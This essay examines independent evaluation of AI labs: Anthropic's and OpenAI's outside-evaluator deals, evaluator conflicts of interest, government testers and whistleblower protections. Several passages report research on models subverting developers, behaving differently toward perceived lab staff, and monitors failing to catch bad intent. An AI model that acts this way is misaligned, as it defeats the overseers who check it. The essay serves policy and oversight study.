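Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a chimney. When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, a pattern that real emissions would be very unlikely to produce. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more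 truthfully in the treatment group, so the difference wasn't simply due to more honest firms being in that group.

Plants in the treatment group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a truthful report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

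The experiment tested several changes together, so the main comparison can't show how much each one contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than many plants had been paying, so part of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford real measurements.

### What the experiment implies for AI

The direction of the result probably applies to AI evaluation too. An AI evaluator who depends on the laboratory for work has much the same reason to be lenient as a Gujarati auditor had, even if evaluators who publish their methods are less likely to invent results. The 80% figure is specific to Gujarat, because the old system there was so corrupt that there was a lot to improve.

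Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A fund employing 60 evaluators at $500,000 each a year, including their equipment, would cost $30 million a year, about as much revenue as Anthropic received every six hours in the first nine months of 2026. Several laboratories could easily share that cost, and no single one could cut off funding for an evaluator it disliked.

Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Only a few organisations can test whether a model schemes against its developer, and they differ from the ones that understand biological weapons. If four organisations are qualified, but one sells software to the laboratory and another has just hired two of the laboratory's former employees, only two are left to choose from.

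Measurements of an AI model are in one way easier to repeat than measurements of a chimney's emissions, which change from day to day. A saved copy of a model stays the same, so another team can run exactly the same test on it. Open-ended work is harder to check. If a second team finds a danger that the first missed, the first may have been lenient, unlucky or worse at writing prompts. A fund could check evaluators more fairly by giving them models with planted faults, as Marks and colleagues did, without telling them which models had the faults.

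The plants also reduced pollution because somebody could punish them. An AI evaluator's report goes to the company and perhaps the public, but a truthful report may change nothing unless a law or the company's board attaches a consequence to a bad finding.

### Anthropic lets METR in

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

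UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. CNA reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, whereas UA.News reports that Anthropic may remove these categories of information from a publication. The difference could matter because an evaluator who has seen the architecture can take it into account even if she can't publish it.

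Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier for now and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

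These terms came out of a negotiation. CNA notes that earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access.

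Anthropic had good reason to expect criticism from METR, which had found the company's argument inadequate in May, so it was at least not seeking praise when it invited METR back. But Anthropic still chose its reviewer, and presumably it also decides whether METR stays.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. It signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs".

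METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample saved copies of the model, training records and the output of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for another assessment of those monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

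Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that they will test:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claims are specific enough to be shown wrong, which makes this assessment more like an audit than most AI evaluations are. Apollo will publish two reports and will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, even when this removes the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

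OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule may well deter an employee who has a concern about her manager.

Under an attestation rule, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a monitor's alerts for a week because of a deadline. The monitoring records may show that nobody answered the alerts, but they won't show why, and Apollo can't look for the reason in the company's internal messages because none of the assessors has access to them. If OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's story, Apollo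 can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions.

There is a case for the rule because employees can be mistaken or have grudges, and an outsider who has been at the company for three weeks may not be able to tell. But OpenAI could protect itself against errors by replying publicly to a draft, which wouldn't give it control over the evidence.

The terms are better than those OpenAI offered in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitors between July 21 and August 11. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They also hadn't verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the faults affecting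 its live safeguards.

The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; AI companies supply free use of models | Varies: METR relies on donors, Apollo's policy is to charge market rates, Goodfire has investors |
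| What may they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, with some exclusions | Agreed models, runs and records; Apollo may talk to pre-approved staff; nobody sees internal messages |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly | Assessors, after OpenAI's redactions; Apollo also needs attestation or other proof for what staff say |
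| What do they hope for? | Continued access, and perhaps jobs at a laboratory | The same, and for some of them sales of their own products |

An evaluator who tests a model through the company's own systems might see better behaviour than a customer would, because the model may take the evaluator for an employee. In August, Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, and that their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI laboratories. The effects were small on average, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

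### How the evaluators pay their bills

METR is funded mostly by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies, but they have given it what it calls significant free tokens, which let it use their models without paying. Its supporters include foundations, individuals from a trading firm and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

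METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of laboratories, though not senior decision-makers, and only if they made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier AI company. This closes an obvious gap but costs METR potential donations, since these employees have become very rich and many of them care about safety.

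Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, because it believes evaluators should be fairly paid. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. A fixed fee removes the immediate financial reward for a favourable result, but the evaluator may still hope that such a result will lead to another contract. METR has no such hope of payment because donors fund it, but it would still lose much of its work if a company withdrew its access.

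In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for investors while pursuing a declared public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing too fast for a nonprofit to serve. It reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The mission director can object to a decision, but the other two directors can outvote them.

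Transluce is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders, but its donors could still have an interest in a laboratory. Anthropic was among the investors when Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in 2025, so one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by OpenAI's main rival. That ownership might make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI than a neutral evaluator would be, or more careful about what it says, and readers of its reports should know about it.

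### Can six people check a laboratory?

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners regulators keep inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic has about 880 employees for each of them.

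Outside auditors don't have to read everything. As with comprehension audits, a random sample is much more likely to reveal general carelessness than to catch a single terrible mistake. If METR examined a random 40 of 1,000 safety decisions, it would have about an 87% chance of finding a bad one if 50 were bad, but only a 4% chance if just one was.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sees staffing as another limit. He told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can check that role's work. More money would help only slowly. METR has $71 million in new commitments, but it has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as companies that pay in shares.

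Working inside a company's offices also affects evaluators' independence. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The experiments on auditors support her, since professionals tended to favour a client they had only read about. But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than documents, and it is hard to give them that access without friendships forming. Rotating staff every few months would limit the friendships, but auditors would leave just as they were learning how the company works.

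### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several researchers who say the November terms fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She compares this to an employee being allowed to discuss company business only with approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

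OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. The company presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly meets them. He notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge.

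OpenAI has real secrets to protect. According to CNA, laboratories worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. But secrecy alone doesn't explain OpenAI's restrictions, because Anthropic has similar secrets and gave METR access on much broader terms. OpenAI can fairly reply that Anthropic offers these terms to only one evaluator, and that SecureBio has fewer rights to publish than Apollo does.

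On September 29, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, it accepted a pilot with OpenAI that gave it much less access, and called the pilot an ambitious first step. Accepting was probably sensible, because Apollo should learn more from four months of limited access than from refusing on principle. It also shows that OpenAI had the stronger bargaining position, since OpenAI could have picked another evaluator and Apollo had no other laboratory to examine on better terms.

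On the published terms, OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. It has done something useful and smaller, and it might still do the rest.

### Evaluators with something to sell

Apollo also makes Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents for customers. Its website displays praise from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and from OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who is glad that "OpenAI is working with them". Apollo says that Watcher already monitors trillions of tokens a month. One claim Apollo is testing at OpenAI is that monitors would detect a model's bad intentions. A finding that such monitoring hardly works could hurt Watcher's sales, while a finding that OpenAI's monitors are bad but better ones could work would help sell it. These incentives don't mean that Apollo will slant its results, but a finding that goes against its commercial interest deserves more weight.

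Goodfire is a clearer case because it uses its own platform to help OpenAI debug training runs and reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that a client has tried to buy may have a financial reason to stay on good terms with that client.

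Anthropic has a similar problem with Faculty, an AI company it is arranging to work with on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. An unfavourable evaluation from Faculty could embarrass Accenture in front of the customers to whom it recommends Claude.

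The people who build monitors tend to know best how monitors fail, and banning every supplier from evaluation work would leave very few evaluators. But companies could at least separate the roles within a single project, so that a supplier helps fix a system and someone else reports on whether it works. OpenAI would lose nothing by calling Goodfire's work technical assistance.

### A small circle

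Many evaluators know the people they evaluate, read the same research and ask the same donors for money. METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. The fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. If he still holds the shares he bought then, some of METR's money comes from a person who gains when Anthropic does well.

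Tallinn's donations create only a weak link between METR and the company he holds shares in. METR has many other donors, and Tallinn has spent years paying people to warn about AI, which suggests he isn't trying to promote his shares. METR also says its reports on companies disclose any conflict it can't remove, and it could easily add a line about this one.

Shared beliefs may be a bigger problem than financial ties. METR states on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Someone who joins an organisation with that mission probably leans towards alarm. That can balance a developer's interests, but people with the same worry can also have the same blind spots. All four of OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That focus makes sense after the summer's incidents, but it means the programme doesn't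 cover, for example, the company's tests for biological weapons.

METR now works inside Anthropic and also assesses OpenAI. If its methods miss a kind of misbehaviour, they may miss it at both companies, much as Irregular's open connection affected several customers at once. A second team with different training and donors would be more useful than six additional people from METR, even if that team were somewhat less skilled.

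### Redactions

Companies can insist on redactions under both arrangements. Chiodo thinks a developer that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strict, because a full report on a laboratory's security would also show burglars how to break in. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and this objection is harder to answer.

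METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies had to approve the release of private information, but METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, nothing they had redacted was important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify this statement. It is still a partial safeguard, because METR would have to lie to hide an important redaction, and a lie is much harder to excuse than silence.

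An evaluator with a right to publish can still fear losing future invitations, as METR did when it drafted its Hugging Face report. A fixed term of access would help, such as two years during which the company could end the evaluator's access only for a security breach.

### Government evaluators

A public body can evaluate AI systems without relying on the developer's money. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, has built one of the largest teams in the field. Taxpayers fund it, and its officials decide what to study. However, developers give it access voluntarily, so it too has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

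Governments also have their own interests. On February 14, 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. A government that wants a company's investment and products may not welcome a report that the company's models are dangerous, even if nobody says so to the testers.

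The American counterpart is in a weaker position. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 8 that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials made the claim anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

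CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now filling in. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safe particular systems are, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

By the five questions, CAISSI does well on payment, since no laboratory funds it, but badly on publication, because the public cannot check reports that only the government can read. Under the new reporting line, it may also do badly on future prospects, because an official whose career depends on the White House may hesitate to embarrass companies that the president has just praised for signing his accord. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry.

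Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and at $10 million a year it needs both. Some secrecy is reasonable when a test shows how to attack a power grid. But the centre could publish which models it tested, when, and whether the developer fixed what it found, without revealing methods. The critics will have been too pessimistic if the centre starts publishing this under the new arrangement, including some news that is bad for companies the White House likes.

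## Employees who raise concerns

Some of the company's staff already know where to look for problems, while outside evaluators have to work it out. Suppose a junior analyst in the launch case ran the second biology test and saw the model score 63%. A week later, she opens the launch form and finds 57% in both fields. She could tell her manager, a director, a public official, a reporter or an outside evaluator. Her choice affects whether anyone corrects the number, what the company can do to her and which secrets get out.

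### Objections, disclosures, warnings and leaks

The analyst can object internally by writing to the head of testing. If the copying script caused the error, somebody can correct the form within an hour. If the head of testing's shares influenced the finding, the analyst needs to go to an auditor or a director instead.

A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish an employee for making. The law limits who may receive it and which dangers or offences it may concern. In California, the attorney general is one permitted recipient, and the analyst could give him confidential test results. She needs reasonable grounds for her report, even if it turns out to be wrong. Some internal objections are also protected disclosures.

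Employees can warn the public without revealing secrets. Mowshowitz records that the safety researcher Mikita Balesni, while working at OpenAI, wrote on social media that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Readers learned what an insider believed, but he gave them nothing they could check.

An employee leaks confidential material when she gives it to an outsider without the company's permission or the law's protection. An analyst who emails both scores to a director is objecting internally, but sending the same email to a newspaper would be a leak. Calling it a leak doesn't settle whether she was wrong to send it. Many people would think she was right if she had already gone to the director and the attorney general and the launch was going ahead the next day.

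### What only colleagues see

An auditor could find the missing 63% in the logs, and a share register would list the head of testing's shares. Only a colleague is likely to know about both before the launch, and to have heard a manager ask twice that week whether it would happen on time.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter to the company from twenty House Democrats. The letter says that two employees warned executives, months before the July attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the two employees noticed a missing safeguard themselves and then learned the commercial reason for it from the executives.

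The lawmakers took the story from The New York Times, so it is second-hand. A large company also receives many warnings, and people remember the ones that came true. But the lawmakers say OpenAI left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from their group's leader, Representative Casar.

### Why staff keep quiet

Money is one reason employees may not raise concerns. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee. If an employee with that much stock sees a 10% chance of losing it by speaking up, her expected loss is $150,000, and she gains nothing financially if she turns out to be right.

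Loyalty may also discourage the analyst from complaining. Her complaint might set her friends back six weeks, and if she believes her employer is the most careful company in the race, she may worry about helping a less careful competitor.

Fear of dismissal has some basis in other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the securities regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their responsibilities. These are the employees' own claims, and the sample leaves out everyone whose manager listened and quietly fixed the problem. The analyst therefore can't use the figure to estimate how likely she is to lose her job, but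 it shows what can happen when a dispute becomes public.

Even a modest increase in fear can make it less likely that anyone reports a fault. If ten employees know about one and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. If each person's chance drops to 5%, that figure falls to about 40%. This assumes that they decide independently, which they probably don't, since one dismissal can frighten all ten.

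It is hard to tell how willing laboratory staff are to raise concerns. Wang, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed the July petition asking the US government to slow, or "pace", frontier development, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier laboratory employees. Signing a general petition with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting your own manager, so an anonymous survey, run by an outsider and repeated every year, would be better evidence.

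### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn

Confidentiality clauses forbid staff to reveal certain information, while non-disparagement clauses forbid them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true. Companies need some confidentiality to protect model weights and customers' data. Non-disparagement clauses are much harder to justify on safety grounds, because they block even public warnings that reveal nothing confidential.

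Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity.

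In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little use to them because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against risk-related criticism and to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for people who published confidential information about risks after every other way of reporting them had failed. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other ways had failed.

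OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In July, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission about a complaint they had filed with it, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). They alleged that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive.

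### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers that took effect in January 2026, has its own whistleblower rules. As enacted, they cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The analyst would qualify, but a product manager who overheard her probably wouldn't, and neither would a contractor. A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

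The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that might help a novice make a biological weapon could meet the second condition. An engineer who worried in June that OpenAI's test agents weren't properly isolated would have found that condition harder to meet.

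The remedies are fairly strong. An employee who has suffered retaliation can sue, ask the court to stop the retaliation while the case continues and recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. She has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for other reasons. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and report to their directors every quarter.

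Employees outside SB 53's definition still have California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, says in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, that the existing protections apply when an employee tells the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not a private outsider or the press.

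Congress has been considering a wider rule since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would cover former staff and contractors, and protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have had protection under that standard for decades, and that courts haven't made them wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

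The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on November 5. Grassley had tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, and in June he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither measure passes before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again.

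The bill offers whistleblowers no reward, though Dyck and colleagues' results suggest that rewards matter. In US health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards would be harder to arrange for safety warnings, because preventing a disaster doesn't recover money that could be shared with the employee.

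The European Union's rules are broader in one way. A 2019 directive protects workers, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of listed EU laws, and the AI Act added its own rules to that list with effect from August 2026. Workers can report to their employer or go straight to an authority, and they can go public if neither acts in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. An employer that punishes a worker after a report has to show that it had another reason. Because the directive covers reports of breaches, a danger that breaks no rule may fall outside it, and it is unlikely to help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

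### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been campaigning for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for the slowdown that the July petition demanded.

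The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in several employees and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, of the leak. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

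OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The Indian Express (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI also said it doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns and had championed these researchers' voices. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds OpenAI's claims that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal wasn't an approved tool, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

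The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and say they received no written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says the company had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed the company's secrets from a proposal before sharing it. He says the stated reasons for the dismissals were pretexts. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

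Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account in Financial Express, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked. She says the inbox was mixed with her own on her phone, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive immediately and again asked for the access to be removed. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem, but it is unclear what the problem was.

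### What outsiders can't establish

OpenAI hasn't published what information the three supposedly mishandled, who received it or what harm resulted. Disappearing messages make it harder to determine what happened, since the missing texts might have proved a leak or cleared the senders. Korbak calls using disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That justifies using them with friends, but it is a poor reason to use them for official business with an evaluator.

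An investigation that starts with Greenblatt's contacts will mostly find people who care about safety, whatever the company's motive, so the fact that all three were outspoken about safety is less suspicious than it looks. It would be better to compare them with other employees who used unapproved apps or opened the wrong email. If OpenAI warned those employees but dismissed these three, retaliation would be more likely. In their letter of October 29, the House Democrats asked for part of this information, namely what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal.

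One good piece of evidence in OpenAI's favor is that Korbak had publicly written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he was allowed to say so, so it evidently tolerated his criticism for a while. The lack of written reasons counts against OpenAI. A company can have good reasons to keep personnel matters out of the press, but Balesni has invited OpenAI to send its specific concerns directly to the three, which wouldn't expose anyone's private affairs.

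The company's history adds some suspicion. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner also said the company had officially warned him for sending the board a memo about security. The two sides disagree about that case too, so it justifies asking for evidence in 2026 but can't replace that evidence.

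Both explanations could be true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked if they had been less troublesome. SB 53's burden of proof addresses that situation, but only if the employee had first made a protected disclosure. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, which might count as one if he reasonably thought the danger was catastrophic. His conversations with Greenblatt almost certainly wouldn't count.

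### Talking to an evaluator the company hired

An employee who answers an official evaluator's questions isn't leaking in the ordinary sense, because the company invited the evaluator in. But the invitation has limits. If METR is examining how agents behaved in July, an engineer's job includes explaining a log file but not disclosing the design of next year's model.

The boundary between authorised and unauthorised communication can be awkward, as Greenblatt's case shows. METR had contracted him to help read the logs from the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak talked to him on both OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal. Greenblatt was also a researcher at another organisation and had his own proposal for how companies should design their models. A message to him about the logs could be authorised while one about model design was not.

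The law offers the employee little help. By Bullock's summary, a disclosure to METR would be unprotected because METR is a private organisation, and he thinks such disclosures probably shouldn't be protected. His view is reasonable when the employee picks the evaluator herself, but less convincing when the company has engaged the evaluator and publicly promised to cooperate with it, because the company can avoid the problem by telling staff what they may say.

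Anthropic has done some of this by telling staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered likely to leak. Employees there know at least one subject they must not discuss. But Balesni worried that new architectures would make models harder to monitor, and a complete ban on discussing them could stop staff from raising the same concern with METR. A better rule would let staff describe how a design affects monitoring without explaining how to build it.

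### A channel that answers beforehand

The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Employees also need somewhere to ask whether they may send a particular file, because a hotline handles complaints about things that have already happened.

The company and the evaluator should write down the scope before work starts. The document should name the people on the evaluator's side, the topics and material they may receive, and the messaging tool that everyone must use. The tool can be encrypted, which would meet Korbak's point about security, but it should save the messages. The document should also state that nothing in it limits reports to the authorities, and that staff may always tell the evaluator when they think it is missing something important, even if they can't say what.

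Unclear cases should go to a named person who can decide quickly and doesn't answer to management. This could be the head of internal audit or a member of the board's safety committee who owns no shares in the company. Suppose an engineer wants to give METR a chart showing agents ignoring a monitor, but the chart's labels reveal part of an unreleased design. She sends it to the named person, who replies within two working days that she may share it without the labels. If there is no reply by then, the question goes to the chair of the safety committee. Her manager can argue against disclosure but can't block it.

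When an employee shares a chart to raise a concern, the system logs the time, the recipient and the file's fingerprint, and nobody can edit the entry. If the design in the chart later appears in the press, she can prove what she sent, and the company can see whether anyone else sent more. A manager could use the log as a list of troublemakers, so only the person named in an entry and the auditors should be able to read it without a specific reason. An anonymous channel should remain for people who don't want to appear in the log.

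An accused employee should get the allegation in writing and be able to appeal to someone outside management before a dismissal takes effect. Companies worried about a suspected leaker's access to model weights can cut it off within minutes and keep paying her, with her shares still vesting, while someone independent reviews the evidence. The company should win the appeal if the evidence is strong, and a month's pay is a small expense compared with losing a good researcher by mistake.

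Employees who raise concerns can still be punished quietly, for example with a poor bonus or no invitation to the next project. Internal auditors could check each year whether people who used the reporting channel had left or missed promotion more often than colleagues with similar jobs and similar ratings before the concern was raised. If only a dozen people used the channel in a year, the comparison would be rough, but if nine of them had left, the board would have good reason to ask each of the nine why.

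## Voluntary commitments and legal duties

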